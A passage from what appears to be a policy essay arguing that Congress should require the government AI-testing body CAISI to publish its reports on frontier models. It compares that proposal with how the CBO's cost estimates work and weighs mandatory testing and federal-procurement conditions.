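Good publication practices wouldn't have prevented the June halt, because a superior can still order a testing body to stop. CBO is in a stronger position because the law requires an estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and Congress needs those estimates to apply its own rules. No law makes any similar process depend on a CAISI report.

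Congress could start by requiring CAISI to publish a report on every frontier model it tests, within 30 days of the model's release. If the Commerce Department withheld part of a report for security reasons, it would have to tell the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees what it had withheld and why. An administration could still classify too much, but it would have to justify each decision to members of the other party and couldn't end all publication with an informal instruction.

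This law would not give testers access to models, and it might make developers less willing to volunteer them. Congress could require developers above a certain size to submit frontier models for testing before release. Developers could be required to wait for the finished report but allowed to release the model whatever it found, much as Congress can pass a bill that CBO says is expensive. Congress would also have to set a deadline for the testers, so that a small staff or deliberate delay couldn't keep a model off the market.

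A weaker version would only bar federal agencies from buying a frontier model until a testing body had published a report on it. Developers that wanted federal contracts would then have a reason to cooperate, and agencies would have a reason to keep the testers funded. A developer with little government business could ignore the rule.

None of these procedures would reproduce CBO's usefulness to Congress. Members need its estimates to get their own bills through, so many who dislike a particular score still depend on the office. An AI developer can finish and sell a model without the government's report, and would often prefer that there be no report. Those who need the findings are mostly outside the AI companies, such as businesses defending their networks, agencies buying models and members of Congress writing AI laws. In September, Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous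 self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will check whether they comply. Published test results would give those groups and the administration a way to check.
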